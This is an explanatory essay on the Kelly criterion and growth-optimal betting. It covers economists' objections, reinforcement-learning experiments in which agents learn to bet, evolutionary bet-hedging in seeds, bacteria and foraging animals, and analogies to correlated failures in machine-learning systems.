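Leo Breiman proved in 1961 that the Kelly stake gives the highest long-run growth rate. In Harry Markowitz's version, quoted by Ziemba, a Kelly investor will, with probability 1, eventually move permanently ahead of an investor who keeps to a portfolio with a lower expected log return. This can take a long time. After 100 tosses of the 60/40 coin, a full-Kelly bettor has about a 70 percent chance of being ahead of a half-Kelly bettor.

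In a 1971 paper, *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, the economist Paul Samuelson attacked the usual argument for following the rule. He objected to the belief that, over a long enough series of investments, maximising the geometric mean comes close to maximising expected utility, where utility measures how much a person values each level of wealth. This is true for people whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, but not for people in general.

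The 60/40 coin illustrates his point. Someone whose utility is the square root of wealth maximises expected utility by staking about 38 percent of their wealth on each toss, and someone whose utility is −1/w, where w is wealth, does so by staking about 10 percent. These stakes are the same whether the series has one toss or a thousand. Over a long series both people will almost certainly end up behind a Kelly bettor, but knowing this in advance gives neither of them a reason to change. The cautious one is unwilling to accept the Kelly bettor's bad runs, and the bold one wants a better chance of an enormous win.

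*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) explains why a longer series doesn't help. In a long series, the share of wins is almost sure to be close to its expected value. But the consequences of an unusual share grow exponentially with the number of rounds, and for most utility functions they grow fast enough to determine the best choice. Typical runs determine the choice only with log utility. The cautious person above acts like a Kelly bettor who thinks the coin wins 55 percent of the time, and the bold one like a Kelly bettor who thinks it wins 69 percent.

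Demski goes further, arguing that nearly every good argument for the Kelly rule assumes log utility somewhere. Most people are unwilling to stake everything on a 60/40 coin, and in Demski's view this shows that they don't value money linearly, even for a single bet. Another defence of the rule is that it maximises median wealth over a long series of bets. Demski replies that the median is a poor guide in general because it doesn't reflect how bad the worst 49 percent of outcomes are.

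Demski accepts one argument for Kelly that doesn't depend on log utility, which is that no other strategy can beat it more than half the time. Someone who mainly wants to be richer than their rivals could use the rule for that reason. But the claim is too strong for a short series. On a single toss of the 60/40 coin, someone who stakes 21 percent finishes ahead of the Kelly bettor 60 percent of the time. Over a long enough series, Kelly is very likely to beat any other fixed fraction.

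The physicist Ole Peters tried to remove preferences from the argument. His approach, ergodicity economics, distinguishes an average over many people at one moment from an average over time for one person. A process is ergodic if the two averages agree. Compounding wealth is not ergodic, and Peters argues that individuals should maximise its growth rate over time because each lives through only one sequence of events. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), he acknowledges that for repeated multiplicative bets this rule is mathematically equivalent to log utility. But he bases the rule on the irreversibility of time, and objects that if any utility function is allowed, people can use one to justify reckless behaviour.

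Demski argues that Peters's choice of what to average is ad hoc. Wealth has no useful long-run average when it grows without limit, so Peters averages its growth instead, which brings in the logarithm. Peters must also decide how to treat a real decision as one round of an endless game, and how to do so is not obvious for choices people make only once. I think these are sound objections to a universal rule of rational choice, but they don't affect the growth calculation.

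There is some evidence that people adapt as Peters predicts. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021) reports an experiment in which subjects chose roughly as if they had linear utility when gains and losses were added to their wealth, and roughly as if they had log utility when gains and losses multiplied it. A fixed utility function would not predict that change. But the result only describes how people choose, and a person with different tastes would not be making a mistake.

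Much of this dispute doesn't matter for selection among policies. If selection keeps the policies that end up with the most wealth, the growth theorem predicts which fixed stake will win, regardless of anyone's preferences. The prediction depends on the details of the competition, and Demski mentions a study of an explicitly evolutionary model in which Kelly bettors seem to win only sometimes.

### Agents that learn to bet

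Reinforcement learning normally maximises expected reward, so an agent rewarded with money should learn to overbet. *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts* (Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis, 2026) tested whether playing many rounds in each training episode would change this if the reward stayed the same.

The simpler task offers a safe action that multiplies wealth by 1.2 and a risky one that multiplies it by 0.5 with probability p and by 2.0 otherwise. An agent that maximises expected wealth should switch to the safe action when p exceeds about 0.53, where 0.5p + 2(1 − p) falls below 1.2. An agent that maximises growth should switch when p exceeds about 0.37, where 0.5^p × 2^(1−p) falls below 1.2. Between these two values, the risky action has the higher mean but the lower growth rate, so an agent's choices there show whether it is maximising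 expected wealth or growth.

The researchers trained 40 agents for 10,000 episodes at each setting. Each agent was a small neural network that took its current wealth as input and estimated the value of each action. With one decision per episode, the agents switched close to 0.53. When they made repeated decisions and carried their wealth forward, the switching point moved towards 0.37.

In the second task, an agent chooses what fraction of its wealth to invest. A win triples the invested money and a loss leaves 20 percent of it. Maximising expected wealth means investing everything whenever the chance of winning is above 29 percent. The Kelly fraction instead rises gradually, from zero when the chance of winning is 29 percent to 37.5 percent at even odds and to 100 percent when the chance is 86 percent.

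Verbruggen and colleagues trained twenty agents for 100,000 episodes at each chance of winning, with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 rounds per episode. Each agent chose a fraction of its wealth to invest at the start of an episode, kept that fraction for every round, and received its final wealth minus its initial wealth as the reward. After training on single rounds, the agents roughly followed the all-or-nothing policy. With more rounds per episode, their investments moved towards the Kelly curve, and Verbruggen and colleagues report a close match even with fairly few rounds. Training one network to cover every chance of winning was harder to stabilise and needed more episodes and longer games, but the network's investments also moved towards the Kelly curve.

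### Why repetition might produce caution

Verbruggen and colleagues conclude that repetition teaches agents to maximise growth by exposing them to how wealth develops over time. But the reward in the investment task is still money, and repetition does not change which fraction maximises the expected amount. At even odds, investing a fraction f multiplies expected wealth by 1 + 0.6f each round. Over 20 rounds, investing everything multiplies expected wealth by about 12,000, while investing the Kelly fraction multiplies it by about 58. An agent that maximised its reward exactly would invest everything however many rounds it played. The agents that learned the Kelly fraction were therefore doing badly at the task they were trained on, although that fraction happens to suit a single long run.

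Finite sampling is a likely explanation, though this is inferred from the arithmetic and the experiment did not test it. About 64 percent of that average of 12,000 comes from runs with at least 19 wins in 20, which occur roughly twice in 100,000 runs. An agent would see about two such runs in its whole training, and it would learn to invest everything from them only if it happened to be investing heavily at the time. The typical run has ten wins and ten losses, which leaves an agent that invests everything with 0.6 percent of its starting wealth, so the agent learns to invest less from almost all of its experience.

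The same problem affects any average of compounding runs. Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes*, a teaching page for physics students, notes that rare events govern the expected value of a long product, while the most probable events are likely to dominate a simulation. For continuous random growth, Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion*, calculated that the average of N runs follows the expected value until about time 2 ln N/σ², where σ² is the variance of log growth per unit of time, and then falls towards typical growth. With a variance of 0.2, an average of 256 runs follows the expected value until about time 55. Doubling that time would take 256², or about 65,000, runs. Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, proved that the average of any finite number of runs eventually grows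 at the typical rate.

Baumann and colleagues, whose 2026 review covers this training method, give a similar explanation, that very high outcomes become exceptionally rare as the series gets longer. If the agents are cautious only because they missed those outcomes in training, then many more episodes, or a reward equal to the exact expected wealth, should push them back towards investing everything. If they have instead learned to maximise growth, they should stay cautious even with more training.

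However, if agents also approach the Kelly curve in five-round episodes, finite sampling cannot be the whole explanation. With five rounds at even odds, each possible sequence of wins and losses occurs about 3,000 times in 100,000 episodes, so an agent sees the lucky ones often. Adam, the optimiser in both tasks, may also contribute. It divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which limits how far one enormous win can move the network, but maximising the mean requires such wins to count in full.

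Agents in the simpler task learn from individual decisions, so they can discover the average gain from one risky choice without seeing a complete lucky run. Their loss function, Smooth L1, gives large errors less weight than a squared error would, which pulls value estimates from the mean towards the median. For a single choice at high wealth, this would move the switching point only from 0.53 to about 0.5. The learning rate of 0.8 is also hundreds of times higher than is usual for Adam, so noisy training may have affected the results.

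### Changing the reward

Another experiment suggests that long series do not reliably produce caution. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) used a fair coin that pays 50 percent of the stake on heads and costs 40 percent of it on tails. The formula above gives a Kelly stake of 0.5/0.4 − 0.5/0.5, or 25 percent. They trained an agent for 100,000 episodes with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and rewarded it with the change in its wealth after each toss. They then ran the trained policy 100 times for 1,000 tosses, each time with a starting wealth of 100, and the median final wealth was 0.00025.

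Baumann and colleagues suggest that the agent came to overvalue risky stakes after a few very lucky episodes in training. The timing of the reward may also matter. An agent rewarded after each toss can learn the average gain of 5 percent of the stake almost immediately, without a lucky run. In the investment task, the reward came only at the end of the series, when a few rare runs accounted for most of the average. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

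The 100 test runs had a mean of 115. A million runs of the same policy had a mean of about 48,000, because the larger sample included some much luckier runs. The policy's true expected result is probably far higher still, since a constant stake of about 69 percent would produce the same median and have an expected result of more than 10¹⁶.

Rewarding the agent for the change in the logarithm of its wealth had a large effect. The median run now ended with 5,645 and the mean was 15,883. Under this reward, maximising expected reward also maximises growth, so the agent could do well over a long run without giving up expected reward. It still fell short of the Kelly stake, which would give a median of about 49,800, and some training runs got stuck at a stake of zero.

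The logarithm is the right transformation for this game because wealth multiplies by factors that don't depend on its level. In most environments nobody knows the right transformation in advance, so Baumann and colleagues also developed a method that estimates one from a recorded series of returns. The estimated transformation keeps the size of the fluctuations roughly constant as returns grow. The 2026 review reports that the method produced a winning policy in the coin game and improved results on cart-pole and a simulated robot arm. The method needs a series of returns before it can begin, and it applies the same transformation in every situation, which may not suit more complicated tasks.

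Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, add a growth term to the usual expected-reward objective. A parameter λ sets the term's weight, from 0 (only expected reward) to 1 (only growth). The algorithm estimates growth as the Nth root of the total reward over N steps, keeping the sign if the total is negative. On cart-pole and on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, most values of λ above zero raised both the median and the mean score over 100 test episodes.

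Those gains are weak evidence about compounding, because rewards in both environments are added together rather than multiplied. The root of a sum also differs from the geometric mean of a series of growth factors. For positive totals, the root grows less with each extra point, so it makes an agent averse to spread in its total reward whether or not rewards compound. This caution may well be useful in a task where a crash ends the episode, but it differs from Kelly's.

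*KellyBench* (2026) uses a logarithmic reward to test AI agents that bet on a season of matches at bookmakers' odds. After each matchday, an agent's reward is the logarithm of its new bankroll divided by its old one, so the season's rewards add up to the logarithm of the final bankroll divided by the initial one. An agent that doubles its money and then halves it scores zero, while one that loses its whole bankroll on a single matchday scores minus infinity, however much it had won before.

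## Bet-hedging and who shares the risk

Annual plants face the Kelly bettor's problem, with seeds in place of money. The size of a line of descendants is multiplied by some factor each year, so the line grows at the geometric mean of those factors, and a single factor of zero ends it. Biologists use the term bet-hedging for a trait that lowers a type's average reproduction but reduces its variation between generations enough to raise the geometric mean. Dan Cohen analyzed the case of seeds in 1966 to explain why some plants leave part of their seed ungerminated in the soil, and Montgomery Slatkin wrote of hedging evolutionary bets in 1974. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* describes delayed germination as the classic example of bet-hedging and says field studies have clearly demonstrated it in those desert plants.

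*Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* points out that the geometric mean has a firmer basis in biology than in finance. Paul Samuelson's objection to the Kelly rule depended on investors' preferences, and plants have nothing equivalent.

Suppose a year is wet with probability 0.6 and dry otherwise. A germinating seed leaves 4 seeds in a wet year and none in a dry year, while a dormant seed counts as 1 seed the next year. If all seeds of a type share the weather and a fraction g of them germinates, their number multiplies by 1 + 3g in a wet year and by 1 − g in a dry one. This is a Kelly bet with a stake of g, a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, so the best fraction is 0.6/1 − 0.4/3, or about 0.47. The type then multiplies by 2.4 in wet years and 0.53 in dry years, which gives long-run growth of 31.5 percent a year.

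If every seed germinates, each one leaves an average of 2.4 seeds after a year, rather than 1.65, but the first dry year kills them all. The line's chance of lasting ten years is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent.

Now suppose each seed lands on its own patch of ground, which is wet with probability 0.6, independently of the others. In a large population, almost exactly 60 percent of germinating seeds succeed every year. The population multiplies by 1 + 1.4g each year, so every seed should germinate. A small population still runs some risk at the start. A line that begins with one seed has about a 42 percent chance of eventually dying out, but a line that begins with ten has only about a 1 in 6,000 chance.

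The final case is a single seed that cannot be divided or copied and only has to be alive each year. Extra offspring are now worth nothing. If the seed germinates with probability g, it survives the year with probability 1 − 0.4g, so it should always stay dormant.

| Fraction or probability of germinating | Yearly growth factor, shared weather | Yearly growth factor, independent luck | Chance that a single seed survives ten years |
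|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.47 | 1.315 | 1.65 | 13% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.40 | 0.6% |

The odds are the same in every column, but the best policy is to mix in the first, take the full risk in the second, and take no risk in the third.

### Why a dormant seed is not making a sacrifice

When all seeds share the same weather, a germinating seed leaves 2.4 offspring on average and a dormant one leaves 1, so dormancy can look like self-sacrifice for the good of the type. Brennan and Lo mention in *The Origin of Behavior* (2011) that Cooper and Kaplan interpreted such randomising as altruism in 1982, and that Alan Grafen later replied with a different measure of fitness.

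The sacrifice disappears if we count each seed's offspring as a share of the next generation. When 47 percent of seeds germinate, the population multiplies by 2.4 in a wet year, so a germinating seed's 4 offspring are worth 4/2.4, or 1.67 times an average seed's contribution. It leaves no offspring in a dry year, and 60 percent of years are wet, so its average is 0.6 × 1.67 = 1. A dormant seed is worth 1/2.4, or 0.42, in a wet year and 1/0.53, or 1.875, in a dry year, when the population falls to 0.53 of its size. Its average is 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 1.875, which is also 1. The averages are equal because each surviving seed is a larger share of the population in dry years, when fewer seeds survive.

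In 1995 John McNamara showed that, in general, the best mix results if each individual maximises its relative share. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, object that individuals could do this only if they knew what the rest of the population was doing, which they consider implausible for most of our evolutionary past. A seed can follow a fixed habit of germinating 47 percent of the time without knowing what other seeds are doing.

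### Playing safe and spreading out

Germinating at random is diversified bet-hedging, in which copies of the same type behave differently. In conservative bet-hedging, every copy takes less risk. A hardier plant that left 1.6 seeds in a wet year and 1 in a dry one would average only 1.36, but its geometric mean would be 1.33, slightly higher than that of the best mix of germinating and dormant seeds.

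*Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* explains that diversifying works by making copies' outcomes less correlated. If n copies each have variance σ² in their number of offspring and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). When ρ = 0, this variance shrinks as n grows, but when ρ = 1, it stays at σ² however many copies there are. Conservative bet-hedging lowers σ², and diversified bet-hedging lowers ρ.

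Biologists often use the term "bet-hedging" too loosely, according to *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*. Variety among individuals is not enough to show diversified bet-hedging, since it may not reduce variation in the whole type's success. Caution alone does not show conservative bet-hedging either. If the hardier plant averaged 2.5 seeds a year, playing safe would be best for each plant and would not be a hedge.

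Bet-hedging also depends on how offspring inherit behaviour. If the offspring of germinating seeds always germinated and those of dormant seeds always stayed dormant, the first dry year would wipe out the germinating line and leave one that never grows. The hedge lasts only if each line keeps producing both kinds of seed. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* warns that a mixture of behaviours may come from identical individuals randomising or from several genetic types living side by side. These two explanations are hard to tell apart in the wild.

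### When selection favours caution

Brennan and Lo generalize the seed problem. Individuals live for one period and choose action a with probability f and action b otherwise. Their offspring inherit the same f. If everyone who chooses a has the same random number of offspring, xₐ, and everyone who chooses b has the same random number, x_b, the type that takes over is the one with the highest expected value of log(f·xₐ + (1 − f)·x_b).

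When b is a sure thing, selection favours everyone taking it if it is at least as good as the arithmetic mean of the risky outcomes. If b is no better than their harmonic mean, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/x over the risky outcomes x, selection favours everyone gambling. Between the two means, it favours randomising. Germinating has an arithmetic mean of 2.4 and a harmonic mean of zero, because one of its outcomes is zero. A dormant seed's sure 1 lies between them, so mixing germination and dormancy is best.

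Some dormancy is essential here because germinating seeds leave no offspring in dry years. If they left an average of 0.5 in those years, the harmonic mean would be 1.05 and every seed should germinate, even though all of them would share the same weather.

A little independent luck can produce this change. Suppose each germinating seed has a separate 1 in 8 chance in a dry year of landing in a damp hollow, where it still leaves 4 seeds. In a large population, germinating seeds then leave an average of 0.5 seeds each in a dry year, and no seed should stay dormant. Brennan and Lo prove that, in general, when an outcome has a shared part and an independent part, the independent part affects selection only through its mean. If all the luck is independent, selection favours the action with the higher mean, regardless of spread.

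In *The origin of risk aversion*, Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014) conclude that selection produces risk aversion when reproductive risk is correlated across individuals and risk neutrality when it is not. The degree of aversion depends on how bad the worse outcome is. Suppose the sure option is 3 offspring and the alternative is an even gamble whose worse outcome is 2. Under Brennan and Lo's formula, the two options are equivalent if the gamble's better outcome is 4.5, which makes its average 3.25. If the worse outcome is 1, the better one must be 9, which makes the average 5. Brennan and Lo call the extra 0.25 or 2 offspring an evolutionary risk premium, and it grows without limit as the worse outcome approaches zero.

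The economist Arthur Robson had drawn the same distinction in 1996. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, restate it for consumption. If an individual who consumes c has u(c) offspring on average, selection maximises the mean of u(c) when risk is independent and the mean of ln u(c) when it is shared. Risk aversion, by the standard measure, is then −u″/u′ for independent risk and higher by u′/u for shared risk. When offspring are proportional to consumption, selection makes individuals neutral towards independent risk and gives them the log utility of a Kelly bettor towards shared risk.

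Natural selection could produce an animal that refuses a gamble when its whole population would win or lose together, but accepts the same odds when each animal wins or loses independently. A single measure of the animal's risk aversion would not show this difference.

The result depends on whether the sure thing we compare a gamble with matches its average growth factor or its average growth rate. Suppose a gamble either doubles a population in a year or leaves it unchanged, with equal chances. Its average growth factor is 1.5, but the average of its continuous growth rates corresponds to a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Over many years the gamble falls behind a sure factor of 1.5 and keeps pace with a sure factor of √2. This is why Robatto and Szentes, whose work Robson and Samuelson discuss, found that shared risk to growth rates is neutral in a population without age structure. The two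 comparisons use the same gamble and differ only in the safe alternative, so they are consistent.

The effect of shared risk also depends on age. Robson and Samuelson find that when shared conditions change only rarely, shared risk to fertility at young ages can raise a population's growth, while the same risk at old ages lowers it. So shared risk reliably selects for caution in simple organisms that reproduce once and die, like the seeds here, but less reliably in others.

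### A population of fixed but different attitudes

Heller and Nehama show that a population can hedge without any individual randomising. In one of their examples, each agent can have 2 offspring for sure or take a gamble that gives 1 or 5 with equal chances, with the same outcome for everyone who takes it. The population's long-run growth factor per generation is 2 if all agents play safe and √5, or about 2.24, if all gamble. If two thirds gamble, the average number of offspring is either 4 or 4/3, and the growth factor rises to about 2.31. No single agent can choose "4 or 4/3", because it is an average across agents who made different choices.

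Log utility is the best risk attitude if all agents must share one and cannot randomise. A population with a spread of attitudes does better, because only the bolder agents take a given gamble. In the ideal population, the boldest agents are risk neutral and the most cautious agents value a gamble at its harmonic mean.

Heller and Nehama report that a simple distribution closely approximates the exact one, which is complicated. In the simple one, every agent has constant relative risk aversion, with coefficients spread evenly from 0 (risk-neutral) through 1 (log utility) to 2 (the harmonic mean). Under this rule, seeds with a coefficient below 0.63 germinate, which is about 32 percent of them. Growth would be 28 percent a year, not far below the 31.5 percent of the best mix, even though the rule contains nothing specific to seeds or rainfall.

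If measured one by one, these agents would show firm and very different risk attitudes. Selection can favour this variety, so the differences don't necessarily mean that selection is incomplete. The model has only one risky option per generation, so it doesn't show what happens when agents can choose among several gambles that fail in different years.

### Growth is not the same as survival

In this example, a type of seed that always stays dormant never dies out, but its geometric mean of 1 is well below that of the best mix. Selection for survival and selection for growth therefore favour different seeds. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, tested how closely the two agree by simulating populations with whole numbers of individuals, each starting with 100.

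In one case, parents divided their offspring between a steady habitat, with a growth factor of 0.98, and a risky one, with a factor of 0.7 one third of the time and 1.2 otherwise. The geometric mean was highest with about 80 percent of offspring in the risky habitat. A mixture was also best for survival, but the best proportion depended on how many generations the researchers waited before counting survivors. In another case, they held the geometric mean at 0.95, so every population was slowly shrinking, and varied only the spread of growth factors. Populations with more variable growth were more likely to be alive after 100 generations.

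These simulations also show that shared luck lowers survival. A formula that treats the 100 founders as separate lines does not match the simulated survival rate, because the founders' descendants all live through the same good and bad years. Okabe and colleagues note that survival improves significantly if individuals disperse to places with different histories.

The geometric mean is a better guide to success in direct competition. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* models two lineages in the same changing environment, where a lineage wins if it finishes larger than its rival without first falling below an extinction threshold. If extinction risk is low, the growth-maximising mix is the equilibrium of this game for any number of generations. But a different strategy may have a better chance of winning against a rival that uses another mix.

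### Bacteria that evolved to switch

In some bacterial populations, a few cells randomly stop growing, much as some seeds stay dormant. This slows the population's growth but lets those cells survive an antibiotic that kills growing ones. Beaumont and colleagues (2009) tested whether this kind of randomness could evolve from scratch in *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a soil bacterium that does not visibly switch between forms. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* (Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues, 2011) describes the method.

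The researchers started 12 separate lines from the same ancestor. After each line had grown for three days in still broth, they spread samples on plates and looked at the shape of the colonies. They excluded every colony that looked like the founder of that round and used one colony of the most common new form to start the next round in shaken broth. After three more days, they applied the same rule and returned the line to still broth. The procedure imitates an immune system that learns to recognise the common form of a microbe and misses a rare one.

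In the ninth round, two of the 12 lines produced bacteria that switched at random between two forms. Their colonies were either opaque or translucent, and each kind gave rise to both. The ability to switch was heritable, and tests found no general increase in mutation rate.

One of these lines had gained nine mutations, one for each change of form, and the last was enough to cause switching even when researchers put it into the original ancestor. Gallie, Libby and colleagues (2015) found in *Bistability in a Metabolic Network Underpins the De Novo Evolution* that this mutation reduces the supply of a chemical that cells use to make both DNA and an outer capsule. When the supply is low, small chance differences determine whether a cell makes a capsule. The ancestor already had this branch point, so the mutation exposed existing randomness.

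This selection rule is closer to survive-every-round selection than the seed example is. A line had to contain a new form to pass a round, and only one colony went forward, however well the others had grown. A lineage that switched often would supply that colony more reliably than one that had to wait for a mutation. Rainey and colleagues also argue that starting each round from a single colony removed the usual disadvantage of hedging, which comes from "wasting" cells on the wrong form.

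They accept that the experiment does not prove this explanation. Ten of the lines produced no switchers, and showing that the rule and the bottleneck were responsible would take many more experiments that varied each in turn. Simulations by Libby and Rainey support the explanation. In them, switchers that started out rare could spread under a wide range of bottleneck sizes and switching rates, even when the exclusion rule was imperfect. Freed and colleagues found no newly evolved switchers in *Salmonella* after seven rounds of simple alternating selection, but the *Pseudomonas* switchers had not appeared by the seventh round either.

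The rule also differs from weather in that a drought kills seedlings whether they are common or rare, whereas the researchers excluded whichever form had founded the round. In Libby and Rainey's simulations, a switcher could succeed even if its alternative form grew poorly, because it only had to differ from the founding form. The experiment is therefore good evidence that selection can create random behaviour, but weaker evidence that selection tunes the randomness to the odds, which the figure of 0.47 depends on.

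### Small populations and gambles with equal means

Individuals' independent luck averages out only in a large enough population. Hintze, Olson and colleagues simulated agents that each play one gamble in their lives, with a payoff of 1/χ with probability χ and nothing otherwise (*Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, 2013). The average payoff is 1 for every χ, so only the spread differs. An agent with χ = 1 always gets 1, while one with χ = 0.1 gets 10 a tenth of the time. Offspring inherit χ, with occasional mutations.

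If spread did not affect selection, χ should drift and average 0.5. In populations of 100, the average over 1,000 runs was 0.69 after 950 generations, clearly on the cautious side. In populations of 5,000 or 10,000, there was little or no preference. The published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 0.22 between runs, so many of the small populations must have ended up with bold agents by chance.

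The size of each competing group mattered more than the total population. When Hintze and colleagues divided 16,384 agents into 128 groups of 128, caution evolved at every migration rate they tested. They suggest that human risk aversion may date from life in groups of about 150. The simulation shows this is possible, but it is not evidence about human history.

Suppose a group always refills to ten members, with places shared in proportion to payoff. Nine members have a payoff of 1, and the tenth gambles on 0 or 2 with equal odds. If the gambler loses, it has no offspring. If it wins, it has 2 of the group's 11 units of payoff, so it gets 1.82 of the ten places rather than 2, because its own win raises the total. It therefore averages 0.91 places, against 1 for playing safe. The gambler's average rises to 0.99 in a group of 100 and 0.9999 in a group of 10,000.

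Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics*, found a somewhat different pattern from Hintze and colleagues. Their cautious agents always got 10, their gamblers got 5 or 15, and each run continued until one type had taken over. The cautious type took over in 53 to 56 percent of runs, with no significant difference between populations of 10 and 1,000. They attribute the disagreement to small differences in the dynamics.

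Those differences probably include the length of the runs and the mutation rate. A disadvantage of 0.01 percent per generation can hardly show up in 950 generations when mutation keeps adding new values of χ. But chance fluctuations also weaken as a population grows, so even a tiny disadvantage can affect the outcome if a run continues until one type wins. Either way, the effect is small. Kolodny and Stern could no longer detect it in their simulations once each agent made ten such choices in a lifetime and added up the payoffs. Hintze and colleagues saw it in theirs only when a single gamble made up most of an agent's fitness.

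When spread reduces fitness so little, something else may decide which risk attitude wins. In *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, Wu and Pulcu (2026) let 1,000 random strategies compete in each of 10,000 simulated environments, and the winners tended to be risk seeking. The agents made noisy choices, but their fitness was calculated from the expected value of each choice, so variance carried no penalty. Wu and Pulcu attribute the result to risk-seeking strategies tracking differences in expected value more precisely and making fewer mistakes. Because this advantage comes from accuracy, the result is little evidence of how selection acts on risk itself.

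### Copies and lineages in machine learning

Several things in machine learning resemble copies of one type, and they share risk to different degrees. Parallel samples are several answers from the same model to the same question. They are drawn independently, but a skill the model lacks is missing from all of them, just as a drought affects every seed in a field. GPT-6 Astra failed some tasks in all 20 of Li and colleagues' runs, and extra samples did not help on those tasks.

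Suppose a company deploys 1,000 copies of a model to work for different users at the same time, and each copy has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail each day and the company can plan for it. If the failures come from a shared flaw that some event triggers one day in 100, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 copies fail together. Randomness in how the copies sample their outputs offers little protection, because they have the same weights and therefore the same blind spots. Running several different models would be closer to diversified bet-hedging, and giving every copy the same cautious rule would be closer to conservative bet-hedging.

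The number of instances of a model depends on demand rather than on reproduction. When one instance fails, the others remain in use unless the developer withdraws the model, which removes every instance at once, including those that never failed. A developer who would withdraw a model after a single disaster is applying survive-every-round selection to the model as a whole, and all its instances share the risk.

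Saved checkpoints are the nearest thing to a line of descent. A developer can continue training from several of them and abandon those that do badly, so some lines do end. But an archived checkpoint is like a dormant seed that never decays. If a training run collapses, the developer can return to the last good copy and lose only time and computing power, so they can accept risks that would be fatal for a plant.

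Evolutionary search produces lineages of policies, and a policy's descendants can disappear altogether. If the search tests every policy in a generation on the same problems, the policies also share some of their luck. Evolution strategies don't keep separate lineages, because they merge their copies of the policy after every step.

Gradient training updates one policy and has no lineages that can die out. Suppose a policy is trained to choose between germinating and staying dormant, and its reward is the number of seeds it leaves. Plain policy-gradient training raises the average reward, which is 2.4 for germinating and 1 for dormancy, so it moves the policy towards always germinating, whether or not the samples share the same weather. A dry batch makes germinating slightly less likely but does not shrink the next batch. Rewards are added across batches, not multiplied, so one bad year cannot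 reduce the total to zero.

Shared luck can still affect GRPO, for a reason unrelated to extinction. Suppose the chance of a wet year falls to 0.4. Germinating still averages 1.6 seeds, compared with 1 for dormancy. It beats dormancy by 3 seeds in a wet year and loses by 1 in a dry year, but if all the samples in a group share the weather, dividing by the group's standard deviation removes this difference in size. GRPO then reinforces dormancy because it wins more often. If each sample has its own weather and the groups are large, GRPO reinforces germinating.

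With the original odds, GRPO moves towards germinating every time in both cases. Once the policy always germinates, all the samples in a group that shares dry weather score zero, so a drought that would have ended the line of plants does not change the policy.

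## When selection favours gambling

Survival selection can favour gambling when the safe option isn't enough to pass the round. In the earlier examples it was always enough, because a dormant seed lives through any year and the delivery robot's safe route never destroys it. Suppose instead that a safe action scores 5 points and a risky one scores 0 or 12 with equal chance. If a round requires 4 points, the safe action always passes and the risky one passes half the time. If a round requires 8, the safe action always fails, so only policies that take the risky action can survive.

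A gamble that paid 0 or 9, with a mean of 4.5, would do just as well in both cases, so the gamble's higher mean of 6 doesn't explain this. Selection can also favour gambling that rarely succeeds. If each of ten rounds requires 8 points, a policy that always gambles survives all ten about once in a thousand attempts, while a policy that plays safe in any round never does.

### Thresholds and hungry animals

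Biologists encountered this problem in small birds, which must eat enough by dusk to survive a cold night. Suppose a bird needs 100 units of food and can forage in a steady place or a variable one with the same average. Suppose also that its intake is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 units in the steady place and 20 in the variable one. Its chances of survival are then as follows.

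| Expected intake | Survival in the steady place | Survival in the variable place |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | over 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 110 | 84% | 69% |
| 90 | 16% | 31% |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 0.6% |

Under the energy-budget rule, a bird should avoid variance when it expects more food than it needs and seek variance when it expects less. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* traces the rule to a 1980 experiment by Caraco and colleagues, who let yellow-eyed juncos choose between a feeder with a fixed number of seeds and one with a varying number and the same mean. The birds preferred the fixed feeder when their energy budget was high and the varying one when it was low. Stephens soon turned the pattern into a formal rule. Lim and colleagues later objected to reading the rule as a simple switch, because animals should become indifferent when their budget is very high or very low. At those extremes,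 the choice of place hardly changes the bird's chances, as the top and bottom rows of the table show.

Later experiments give the rule mixed support. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided variable patches when travel between patches was short, but were indifferent when it was long and food therefore came more slowly. This shift is in the predicted direction, but the rats did not become risk seeking. *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice* found the opposite of the prediction: mice with free access to food and water were neutral between a safe and a risky lever, and depriving them of either made them clearly risk averse. This refutes the rule only if a hungry mouse expects to fall short of the threshold. A laboratory mouse that is always fed eventually may be hungry without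 being anywhere near it.

de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, apply similar reasoning to people. In their model, people just above the level of resources that covers their basic needs have much to lose and should avoid risk, while people below it have little to lose and should take risks. They report supporting evidence from the UK and France. If they are right, a survey that averaged over poor people could find no unusual attitude to risk, even though poverty had pushed some of them towards caution and others towards gambling.

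### Deadlines

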